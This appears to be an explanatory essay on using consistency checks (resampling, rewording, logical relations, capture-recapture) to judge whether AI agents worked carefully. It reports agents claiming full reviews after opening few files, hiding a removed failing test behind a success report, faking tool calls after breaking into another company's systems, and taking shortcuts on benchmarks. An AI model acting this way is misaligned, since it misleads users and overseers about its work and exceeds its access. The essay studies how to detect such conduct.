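# Consistency checks as indirect evidence that AI work was done carefully

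## Careful work and why it is hard to observe

A consistency check compares two or more outputs that ought to agree. An overseer can do this without knowing the right answer, so the method suits work that nobody has the time or skill to check directly. Much of the work AI agents do is of this kind. An agent here is a language model connected to tools such as a file reader, a search command or a program that executes code. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final report. One complete attempt at a task is called a run.

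In July 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a run of this kind to Fortune (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). In Russell's account, a user asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to work through 80 files one by one, noting any problems and fixing those it could. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11. Russell was retelling someone else's experience, and the story doesn't show how often such things happen.

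The user in that story had delegated the reading, as users usually do. Anthropic ran a classifier over sessions with Claude and found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent therefore chooses most of the steps that make work careful or careless.

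Chance also affects those choices. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same agent may open different files from one run of a task to the next. ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, yet it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

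In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader often gives one score to a whole run. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can then reinforce the intermediate steps of a high-scoring run without anyone having examined them. If the model skipped a step in a run that looked successful, training can reinforce that too.

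### Evidence from use and from tests

In the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes first-hand how AI agents did careless work. He found that on large, loosely specified tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quite consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where a reader could not easily see whether the work was complete. When he asked it to reproduce a published research result and try some variations, it often skipped substantial pieces without saying so. In another case, he asked it to convert a code base to asynchronous execution, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they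 covered had not changed. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model answered that it had not.

Telling the model to be thorough helped only partly. Greenblatt let the agent stop only after it had printed a sentence declaring the whole checklist complete, but the agent sometimes printed the sentence when the checklist was unfinished.

Most of this rests on one person's use of two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on impressions other users shared with him. Greenblatt points out that he gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them alone for long stretches, which probably makes the failures more common and easier to see. For many of his examples, he is also unsure how much of the problem was a lack of ability and how much was cutting corners. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles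 to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He was more confident of improvement in premature stopping than in overselling. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and no program can verify the result.

His year runs until April 2027. In the meantime, Smyth and colleagues have tested newer models under more controlled conditions. Their OverclaimBench consists of five review jobs, each with 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. They gave each job to twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, usually 20 times per model, and used the record of each run to determine which files had reached the model. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least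 one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The final response was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, either because it claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). In one run that closely resembles Russell's story, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported having read all 240 in full.

These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The problem looks much milder in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with agents, and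 in 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. "Severe" means flagrant or consequential, so many of the quiet omissions that OverclaimBench counts would not qualify, and the gap between the two studies is smaller than the percentages suggest.

Models also differ in how often they take shortcuts, which produce an answer without the work the task calls for, such as by finding a hidden answer key. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures this rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (October 2026) gives it as 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. A user who knows these figures still does not know whether the model took shortcuts on a particular report.

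### What care is

Care means taking the steps needed to base an answer on the evidence: reading the inputs, checking intermediate results, and reporting anything left undone. This definition covers what the agent did during the run, not its intentions, which may be impossible to establish.

As a running example, suppose a company gives an agent 80 supplier contracts and asks which ones contain an automatic-renewal clause, which extends a contract unless one side gives notice in time. The answer is a list of contracts. A careful agent opens all 80 and reads enough of each, including any amendments at the back, to determine whether it contains the clause. It then rechecks the doubtful ones and names any file it could not open.

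Correctness is a separate matter: whether the list is right, however the agent arrived at it. The two can combine in four ways.

A careful agent can still be wrong. It may read everything it was given but misjudge the phrase "continues from year to year" in a contract, or not know about an amendment that cancels a clause because nobody gave it the folder. In OverclaimBench, runs that had accessed every file still missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Not all of those runs were careful, since 17.8% of them had read less than half of the lines.

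An agent that is careless but right poses a difficult case for an overseer. Suppose the agent opens 11 contracts, finds the clause in every one, assumes that the other 69 follow the same template and lists all 80. If they do follow it, the list is perfect. Smyth and colleagues describe a similar real run, in which GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs and checked their steps. Only 57% of the lines had reached the model, yet it found all three planted errors. If the company had changed its template halfway through the 80 contracts, the agent would have been careless and wrong. Claude Fable 5 once touched 41 of 100 files in a security audit, claimed to have read the full source code, and found none of the four defects.

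Agents that read the evidence are more likely to be right. In OverclaimBench, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when some or all of it had not. But an overseer who learns only that a list is correct cannot tell whether the agent read the contracts or guessed from the template. Guessing will fail as soon as a batch arrives from a different supplier.

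A definition of careful work based on needed steps must allow for an agent that skips a step for a good reason. Suppose two of the 80 files are copies of the same contract, and the agent confirms this by comparing them byte by byte, then reads only one. That run is careful because the comparison provides the evidence that a second reading would have provided. If the agent instead infers that the contracts are identical only from their similar file names, it is careless, even if they turn out to be identical. The two runs differ in whether something the agent observed supports skipping the step.

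Searching in place of reading is harder to judge. A search for the word "renew" across the contracts would catch most of the clauses but miss the one that runs "for successive terms of twelve months". Whether a search is enough depends on how the contracts word the clause, which the agent would have to find out first. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 used searching in a defensible way. Given 221 files of a payments service, it reported that it had read about 100 in full and listed the patterns it had searched for in the rest. It missed two of the four planted defects, but searching didn't cause the misses, since it had read all four of the relevant files in full.

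Russell's user asked the agent to go through each file, so an agent that skips one has omitted something the user asked for, even if it proves that reading the file was redundant. The last part of the definition requires the agent to report the omission, and the user can then decide whether the reason was good enough.

Care also differs from three things that people easily mistake for it. One is effort, measured in tokens or time. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, found that a very thorough exit checklist made Opus 4.6 spend too much time on unproductive steps and, on balance, seemed to make the results worse. The byte-by-byte comparison above, by contrast, saves effort without making the work less careful.

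Greenblatt writes that he virtually never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its own work. If models sound equally confident whether or not they worked carefully, an overseer can learn almost nothing from their tone about how careful they were.

Disclosing a gap is part of both honesty and care, but the two are otherwise separate. An agent that opens only 11 of 80 contracts and says so is honest, but it has not done the reading. If it read all 80 and then concealed a clause it found, it would be dishonest despite having done the reading. In OverclaimBench, runs that admitted incomplete coverage missed 76.8% of the planted defects, compared with 58.2% for runs that falsely claimed a complete review. Part of the difference comes from the proof-checking job, where admissions were more frequent and the errors harder to spot. The admissions did at least warn the user to look elsewhere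 for assurance.

### Reports, long answers and reasoning traces

The model whose work is in question also writes the final report, so the report may misstate how carefully the work was done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Zhang (2026) collected cases from SWE-chat in which an agent later admitted that its report had been unfaithful. Overstated success was the most common of the four categories. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. Agents make these admissions only when something prompts them, so the collection leaves out every false report that nobody questioned.

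A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In the payments job, GPT-5.6-terra accurately wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But a model can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra never opened 85 of the files.

The length of an answer is also a poor guide to how carefully the work was done, because it mostly reflects what training rewarded. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade answers during training tended to favour longer ones, which look more thorough, and that models learned to write at length as a result. Developers then often push models toward shorter answers to save money, and if they go too far, the models do less than the user asked. Greenblatt noticed that unfinished work often came with a long list of everything the agent had done.

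Many models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which the model works through a problem before it acts or answers. A trace sometimes shows that a run was careless. Zhang, in the Transluce study, reproduces a session in which the agent mentions in its reasoning that it removed a failing test, but reports in its summary for the user, with a green tick, that it has converted the integration tests. A trace without such an admission is much weaker evidence that the work was careful. Smyth and colleagues point to earlier research in which models' written reasoning left out what had actually driven their answers, and in Greenblatt's experience Opus typically dropped parts of a task without giving a reason anywhere in its output.

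The log of tool calls is better evidence than any of these, because software rather than the model ordinarily writes it. A log would have quickly settled Russell's case. But it is more useful for exposing a careless run than for certifying a careful one, because it shows that a text reached the model but not what the model did with it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some runs certified it. The reports from those runs restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file had contained the standard argument, and claimed a line-by-line check. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it without verifying the one in the file. In the same way, an agent checking the contracts could open contract 37, recognise the supplier's usual wording and miss the sentence that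 departs from it. Logs are also not always trustworthy. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, the research organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

An overseer who cannot observe care directly can still obtain more answers and compare them, though what their agreement proves must be argued separately. A resampling check repeats the identical task in separate runs, producing, say, five lists of contracts to compare. A paraphrase check repeats the task in different words with the same meaning, such as asking which contracts are extended unless a party gives notice. A logical check asks different questions whose answers must be consistent by logic or arithmetic. For example, the number of contracts with the clause and the number without it must add up to 80. A decomposition check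 compares the answer about the whole with separate answers about its parts, such as eight batches of ten contracts.

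## Repeating and rewording a task

### Running the task again

A resampling check begins with k separate runs of one task, where k is often between three and ten. Every run starts with the same instructions, the same files and an empty conversation, and must not have access to earlier runs' conclusions. A language model carries nothing over between separate conversations unless software feeds it back, but an agent can leave traces in the files it works on. If the first run saves its list of renewal clauses in the contracts folder, the second may copy it. The overseer therefore restores the folder to its original state before each run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a study of question-answering agents, Mehta (2026) kept runs separate by making each one a new request with a fresh random seed. The agents' tools could only read from a fixed collection of texts, so no run could change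 the texts available to the next.

The runs also have to be able to differ. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. When Mehta first ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, he set a temperature that should have produced variety, yet more than 99% of its runs took identical actions. The service did not fully apply the temperature until he also changed top-p, a setting that limits the choice to the more probable tokens. An overseer who missed this would have mistaken ten matching runs for strong agreement, when they provided no more evidence than a single run.

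The next step is to convert differently worded answers to one form, so that "24 contracts" and "twenty-four" count as the same answer. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, describes three ways to do this. An ordinary program can extract a number, match an option letter, or execute submitted code and record whether it passes. For free text, software can turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group answers whose numbers are close together. Another language model can also sort the answers. Any of these methods may overstate agreement by merging answers that differ, or understate it by separating answers that mean the same thing. Mouzouni recommends ordinary programs wherever they are feasible. A language model that sorts answers from models in its own family could share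 their biases.

The overseer can then compute the agreement rate:

s = (count of the most common answer) / k

Suppose five runs report 24, 24, 24, 26 and 19 contracts with a renewal clause. The most common answer appears three times, so s = 3/5 = 0.6. But two runs can both report 24 and count different contracts, so it is safer to compare the lists file by file, treating each contract as a yes-or-no question. Easy contracts can then make the average agreement rate high even when the runs disagree on the harder ones. If the five runs agree on 70 contracts and split three to two on the ten that require judgement, the average is (70 × 1 + 10 × 0.6)/80 = 0.95.

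The agreement rate also ignores how the remaining answers are spread. Answer entropy takes all of them into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of runs that give each distinct answer, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when all runs agree and grows as the answers scatter. If ten runs split six to four between two answers, the agreement rate is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97. If six agree and the other four each give a different answer, the agreement rate is still 0.6, but the entropy rises to 1.77. A six-to-four split on the contracts may mean that the instructions allow two readings, for instance on whether an amendment that cancels a clause counts. Scattered answers look more like guesswork or like runs that stopped at different points.

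Three runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent would agree with itself over many runs. An agent that gives one answer 60% of the time will give it three times in a row in about 22% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Mehta derives a general margin of error, √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), where k is the number of runs and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a 5% risk, the margin for three runs is 0.78, which is too wide to be useful, and the margin for twenty is still 0.30. This bound is cautious, and in practice small numbers of runs were more informative than it suggests.

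Extra runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't make the most common answer more likely to be right. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. The wrong answer has about a 68% chance of being the majority answer in five runs, and about a 93% chance in 51 runs. Mouzouni calls this a "stable hallucination". He also shows that runs provide less information when they are correlated for reasons other than the task, such as a shared fault in the software that groups their answers. If ρ is the correlation between runs, K runs provide roughly as much information as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten runs with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to fewer than three independent runs.

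### Agreement on answers and agreement on actions

Runs can also agree or disagree in the actions the agents take. Five agents might open the contracts in five different orders and return the same list, or they might all make the same searches and then judge the phrase "continues from year to year" differently. The record of actions is more direct evidence of care than the final answer, but most differences in it, such as the order in which agents read 80 files, are harmless. A difference in how many files they opened is much better evidence of whether they read them properly.

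Princeton researchers who track the reliability of agents score consistency separately for an agent's mix of actions, the order of those actions and whether it succeeds. Their *Key Findings* describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. Their *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports results from a simulated airline customer service test. The agent ranked highest for consistency was more consistent in its mix of actions (0.88) than in their order (0.79) or in whether it succeeded (0.77).

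Runs can also agree with each other when the work is poor, which is more dangerous for an overseer who relies on agreement. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs of an expense-reimbursement task, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. A check that only compared outcomes would rate Qwen as erratic and Doubao as steady, even though Qwen nearly finished the task twice and Doubao never came close. Similarly, if five runs all open the same 11 contracts and then stop, their actions agree perfectly even though every run was careless.

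### Agreement and correctness in 8,000 runs

Mehta, who works at the data company Snowflake, presented his study at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. He took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The agent had ten paragraphs to choose from, eight of them irrelevant, and could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Mehta tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which now have successors. Each model attempted every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

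He called a task consistent for a given model if the ten runs followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. In his test of answering only when runs agree, he compared the runs' final answers instead of their actions.

| Model | Accuracy over all runs | Accuracy on consistent tasks | Accuracy on inconsistent tasks | Accuracy when three runs agree | Share of questions on which three runs agree |
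|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Accuracy was 82–87% on consistent tasks and 41–65% on inconsistent ones. Much of that gap reflects difficulty, since agents both take more varied routes and fail more often on hard questions. Mehta therefore rated each question by how often all four models answered it correctly, then compared consistent and inconsistent tasks of similar difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. It disappeared for Claude, which answered more than 90% of easy questions correctly whether or not its runs were consistent. After statistical adjustment for difficulty, the correlation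 between the number of distinct routes and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, a weak −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude.

On the 36 hardest questions, consistency was almost a bad sign. Models took a consistent route in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were actually right. For example, the program rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real errors that the model made consistently. When Mehta rescored the hard questions with a more lenient measure, consistent tasks again scored higher, by 9 to 16 points.

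Consistency still predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings. Mehta scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. Over the full set of questions, the best measure of consistency for each model scored between 0.62 and 0.78. On a set of 100 questions, he also asked three of the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. These ratings scored 0.48–0.55, compared with 0.65–0.74 for consistency, and combining the two brought no improvement.

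One way an overseer can use agreement is to vote, taking the most common answer from several runs. With three runs, voting raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points over a single run. With ten, it raised Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points and slightly lowered Gemini's. Earlier research had found that voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points on arithmetic and common-sense questions that models answered in one go. Mehta's explanation for the smaller gains is that an agent that searches for the wrong person at its second step bases everything afterwards on that mistake, and other runs often make the same one.

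The other way is to accept an answer only when all runs agree and to send the rest to a person. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, unanimous answers from three runs were 87–88% accurate, 6 to 14 points better than a single run. But the three runs disagreed on 38–46% of the questions, which someone or something else would have to answer. Requiring five matching answers from GPT-5 raised accuracy to 90.2%, but fewer than half of the questions met that requirement.

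Gemini was the exception. Its three runs agreed on 64.7% of the questions, more than any other model's, yet its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistent errors compared with the rate at which varied runs reached the right answer. His own figures fit that explanation poorly, because the same comparison is worse for GPT-5, whose accuracy rose a great deal. The figures suggest instead that Gemini's runs often reached the same answer by different routes. All three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of all questions, but consistent routes to a wrong answer account for at most 9%. In the remaining cases, the runs must have reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Varied action records therefore don't guarantee that matching answers are sound.

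Each model was consistent but wrong on between 5.5% and 10% of all tasks. These tasks limit what either method can detect, because the runs show no sign of a problem. They also make up a larger share of a more consistent model's failures, accounting for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's.

In a separate small study, Mehta tested software repair on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects on which tests decide whether a repair works. He used ten bugs from the astronomy library Astropy and ran each model five times on each bug. Claude's repairs passed in 58% of runs, GPT-5's in 32% and Llama's in 4%. Of Claude's failures, 71% came from repeating the same wrong interpretation in every run of a task. Thoroughness sometimes entrenched the mistake. One bug made Astropy silently convert a certain kind of table column, and the proper repair was to remove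 the conversion. Claude instead added a warning and left the conversion in place, spending 30 to 50 steps per run, and all five runs failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way in only seven steps.

Both studies measured correctness rather than care. A Claude run that read the relevant code and tested its warning may have been careful in most respects and still failed. On HotpotQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia, a model could recall an answer from training, skip the second paragraph, and still be scored as correct ten times out of ten. To learn whether agreement correlates with care, a researcher would have to check which paragraphs each run retrieved and whether they supported its answer.

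### Changing the words

Repeating a task in the same words cannot reveal that the answer depends on those words. Suppose an overseer asks which of 80 contracts contain an automatic-renewal clause. A hurried agent might search the files for "renew" and list the matches. In ten runs, it would perform the same search each time and miss every clause that doesn't use the word. If the overseer instead asks which contracts are extended unless a party gives notice, the hurried agent is likely to search for "extend" or "notice" and return a different list. An agent that reads the contracts should give nearly the same list for both questions.

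Disagreement counts against the agent only if the two versions mean the same thing. "Which contracts will still be running next year?" is similar to a question about automatic renewal, but it also covers every contract with a long fixed term. Even a faithful rewording can help the agent. The version about notice explains what automatic renewal is, so a model with a poor grasp of the term may do better on it, and the difference would then reflect knowledge more than effort.

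Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took unusual care with their paraphrases. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several for each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. A second program, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, had to find that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Finally, people examined about 1,250 of the pairs, and their verdicts matched those of the automatic filters in 92–98% of cases, depending on the question set.

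The researchers asked 13 models the questions, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3. Two of the four collections tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. The models always took the most probable token, so that changes in the answer would come from the wording, not chance. That setting may not remove chance altogether, because GPT-5 and Llama still varied their actions somewhat at a temperature of zero in Mehta's experiments.

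Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but it changed the answers to many individual questions. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict over all wordings. Yet the original wording and the majority led to different verdicts on 13.9% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others, and on 29.7% the model got at least two different verdicts across the wordings. Across all the models, the original wording and the majority disagreed on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47.55% of questions had conflicting verdicts across their wordings. The 47.55% was for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, on grade-school mathematics. GPT-4.1 had conflicting verdicts on 15% of the same problems. Larger models and models that wrote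 out long reasoning first were more consistent, but every model had some conflicting verdicts.

Imperfect paraphrases explain some of this inconsistency, at least for the stronger models. Faghih and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. GPT-4.1's original verdict then differed from its majority verdict 2.0% of the time, down from 3.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini's differed 1.4% of the time, down from 2.7%. The weaker models' rates barely changed. An overseer who sees a capable agent contradict itself across two wordings should check that the wordings mean the same thing before blaming the agent.

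The verdicts in the study were "correct", "incorrect" and, for factual questions, "not attempted", all of which require an answer key. An overseer without a key would compare the answers themselves, which could reveal more disagreement, since two different wrong answers would no longer count as a match. The study also used single questions with no files or tools, whereas a phrase could steer an agent with 80 contracts at many more points, though the agent would also have more evidence that could correct it. Faghih and colleagues' figures don't show which effect is larger.

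An overseer can distinguish the effect of wording from chance by combining both checks and running each wording several times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a similar design on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It measures how often answers change when the model tries again, how often the majority answer changes when different worked examples precede the question, and how often either happens. For the contracts, three runs of each of three wordings would be enough. If the lists agree within each wording but differ between wordings, the wording is affecting the agent's results. If they differ just as much within a wording, chance is the likelier cause.

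If an agent gives the same answer when a task is reworded, it is less likely to have just reacted to a particular phrase. But rewording won't reveal some other shortcuts. For example, an agent that assumes every contract follows the template of the first 11 will list all 80 contracts however the overseer words the request.

### Estimating what two searches missed

In some tasks, an agent has to find as many items as it can, such as bugs in a program, errors in a set of accounts or clauses in a pile of contracts. Two good runs may return different lists, so an agreement rate that treats each list as one answer will be close to useless. The overlap between the lists is more informative because it can be used to estimate how many items both runs missed.

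The method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals, and *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) cites work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930 for its origin. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. Written with n1 for the size of the first catch, n2 for the second and m for the number that appear in both:

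total ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one run finds 20 renewal clauses in the contracts, another finds 16, and 12 clauses are on both lists. The second run found 12 of the first run's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the clauses, the total is 16 / 0.6, or about 27. Together the two runs found 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 different clauses, so about three are still missing.

The same figures give an estimate of how thorough each run was. The first run found 12 of the 16 clauses on the second run's list, or 75%, and the second found 12 of the 20 on the first run's list, or 60%. An overseer might suspect that a run which missed 40% of the clauses left contracts unread, but would need to check the log, since an agent can also open a contract and overlook a clause in it.

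With numbers this small, the estimate is uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses Chapman's corrected version of the formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which comes with an error estimate. For the contracts, it gives 26.5 clauses, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 31. The lower end is impossible because the runs have already found 24, so the data are compatible with anywhere from zero to about seven missing clauses.

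The formula also depends on several conditions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a work on estimating deaths in Gaza, sets them out for the basic two-list case. The population must not change between the two searches, every item must be equally likely to turn up, finding an item in one search must not affect the chance of finding it in the other, and nobody may confuse one item with another. An overseer can meet the first condition by giving both runs the same 80 files, and the last by recording the file and paragraph of each clause. If a run lists clauses that aren't renewal clauses, the estimate rises because the list grows while the overlap doesn't.

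The other two conditions seldom hold for two runs of one agent. Suppose the contracts really contain 40 renewal clauses, of which 27 use the word "renew" and 13 use other phrases. Both runs search for "renew", skim the matches and find 20 and 16 clauses, with 12 in common. The formula gives 27, as before. That is the correct number of clauses containing "renew", but neither list contains any evidence of the other 13. The formula can't detect a blind spot that both runs share.

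A milder difference between easy and hard items also lowers the estimate. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy clauses and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, a run finds 18 easy clauses and 2 hard ones, 20 in all. About 16.4 clauses will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, although there are 40 clauses. The runs had no contact with each other, but they tend to find the same easy clauses, which makes m, the number on both lists, too large and the estimate too small.

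The estimate can also be too high. If one run reads the first 50 contracts and stops, and another starts from the back and also reads 50, their lists will overlap only in the 20 files both read, and this small overlap raises the estimate. This error is less harmful to an overseer, because a high estimate prompts another search.

A partial remedy is to make the two searches work differently. *What Prediction Markets Can See* combined a keyword search with a search by meaning to estimate how many relevant markets there were in a sample of 2,000. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, so they found 75 distinct markets, and the corrected formula gave a total of about 91. Even then, the two searches probably tended to flag the same markets, which would make 91 too low. The paper therefore uses the figure to diagnose what its searches were missing, not as a count. An overseer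 of the contracts could similarly ask one run to search for terms and another to read each file from start to finish, and treat the result as a lower estimate of the total.

*Context Engineering* (2026) cites Eick and colleagues, who applied the formula to software inspections in which two reviewers examine the same material independently. The overlap between their lists of defects gives an estimate of how many remain. The choice of reviewer matters a great deal. In one case described in *Context Engineering*, one AI tool built a piece of work and another audited it. For false citations, arithmetic errors and references that led nowhere, the builder's chance of noticing a defect was close to zero and the auditor's was close to one. If the builder had reviewed its own work twice, both lists would probably have contained no such defects, and the formula could not have produced an estimate.

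An agent can also mention capture–recapture in its report without carrying it out. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to estimate how many distinct high-value documents a group of sources held. Because some sources repeated one another's content, the instructions required capture–recapture on the overlap between them. The agent named the method in its work but instead drew about thirty documents from each source, had a language model rate them, and scaled up the share that rated well. It had already downloaded the digital fingerprints that would have revealed duplicates but never used them. An overseer who wants the estimate should therefore ask for the separate lists and calculate it from them.

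## Logically related questions and decomposition

A logical check may expose an agent that assumes all 80 contracts follow one template, though rewording the request won't. Suppose the agent lists all 80 as renewing automatically, but names 12 when asked which ones end on their expiry date. A contract can't do both, so at least one of the agent's answers is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to check models on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. The overseer asks questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the overseer can't tell which. Passing any number of these checks doesn't prove that the model made no errors. The paper tests Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. When a position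 has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, but in rare cases it drastically changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances.

The simplest relation is negation, as in the two counts of contracts that must add up to 80. For forecasts, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%. The overseer has to make sure the questions are opposites. For example, having a renewal clause and ending on the expiry date are not opposites, because some contracts may run indefinitely until somebody cancels them.

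A conjunction is a claim that two things are both true. Suppose the agent reports that, of 80 contracts, 40 renew automatically and 60 allow the supplier to raise prices. The number that do both must be between 20 and 40. It can't be lower than 20 because only 20 contracts rule out a price rise, so at least 20 of the 40 that renew automatically must allow one.

Conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, allows a tighter test. If the agent says that 60% of the 40 renewing contracts allow price rises, then exactly 24 contracts must both renew and allow price rises. An answer of 35 falls within the permitted range of 20 to 40 but contradicts the 60%. Totals can be checked in a similar way, since the annual fees in the 80 contracts must add up to the agent's figure for all fees.

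Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. GPT-4 seriously violated negation on 10.9% of question pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models did badly on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. GPT-4 seriously violated it in 58.8% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 68.6%. The researchers asked identical questions four times to measure how much inconsistency was due to chance. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the serious violations they had found with paraphrases.

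### How a bettor profits from inconsistent forecasts

Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of check with its own formula, which makes it hard to compare a failure of negation with a failure of Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025) introduced a common unit based on arbitrage, the profit a bettor could make from the inconsistency whatever happens.

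Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability both to an event happening and to it not happening. If the forecaster bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the event happens and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20, pays out $1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 20 cents.

If the forecaster never changed its prices, the bettor could make unlimited profit from the slightest inconsistency by repeating the trade forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which each trade moves the price. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

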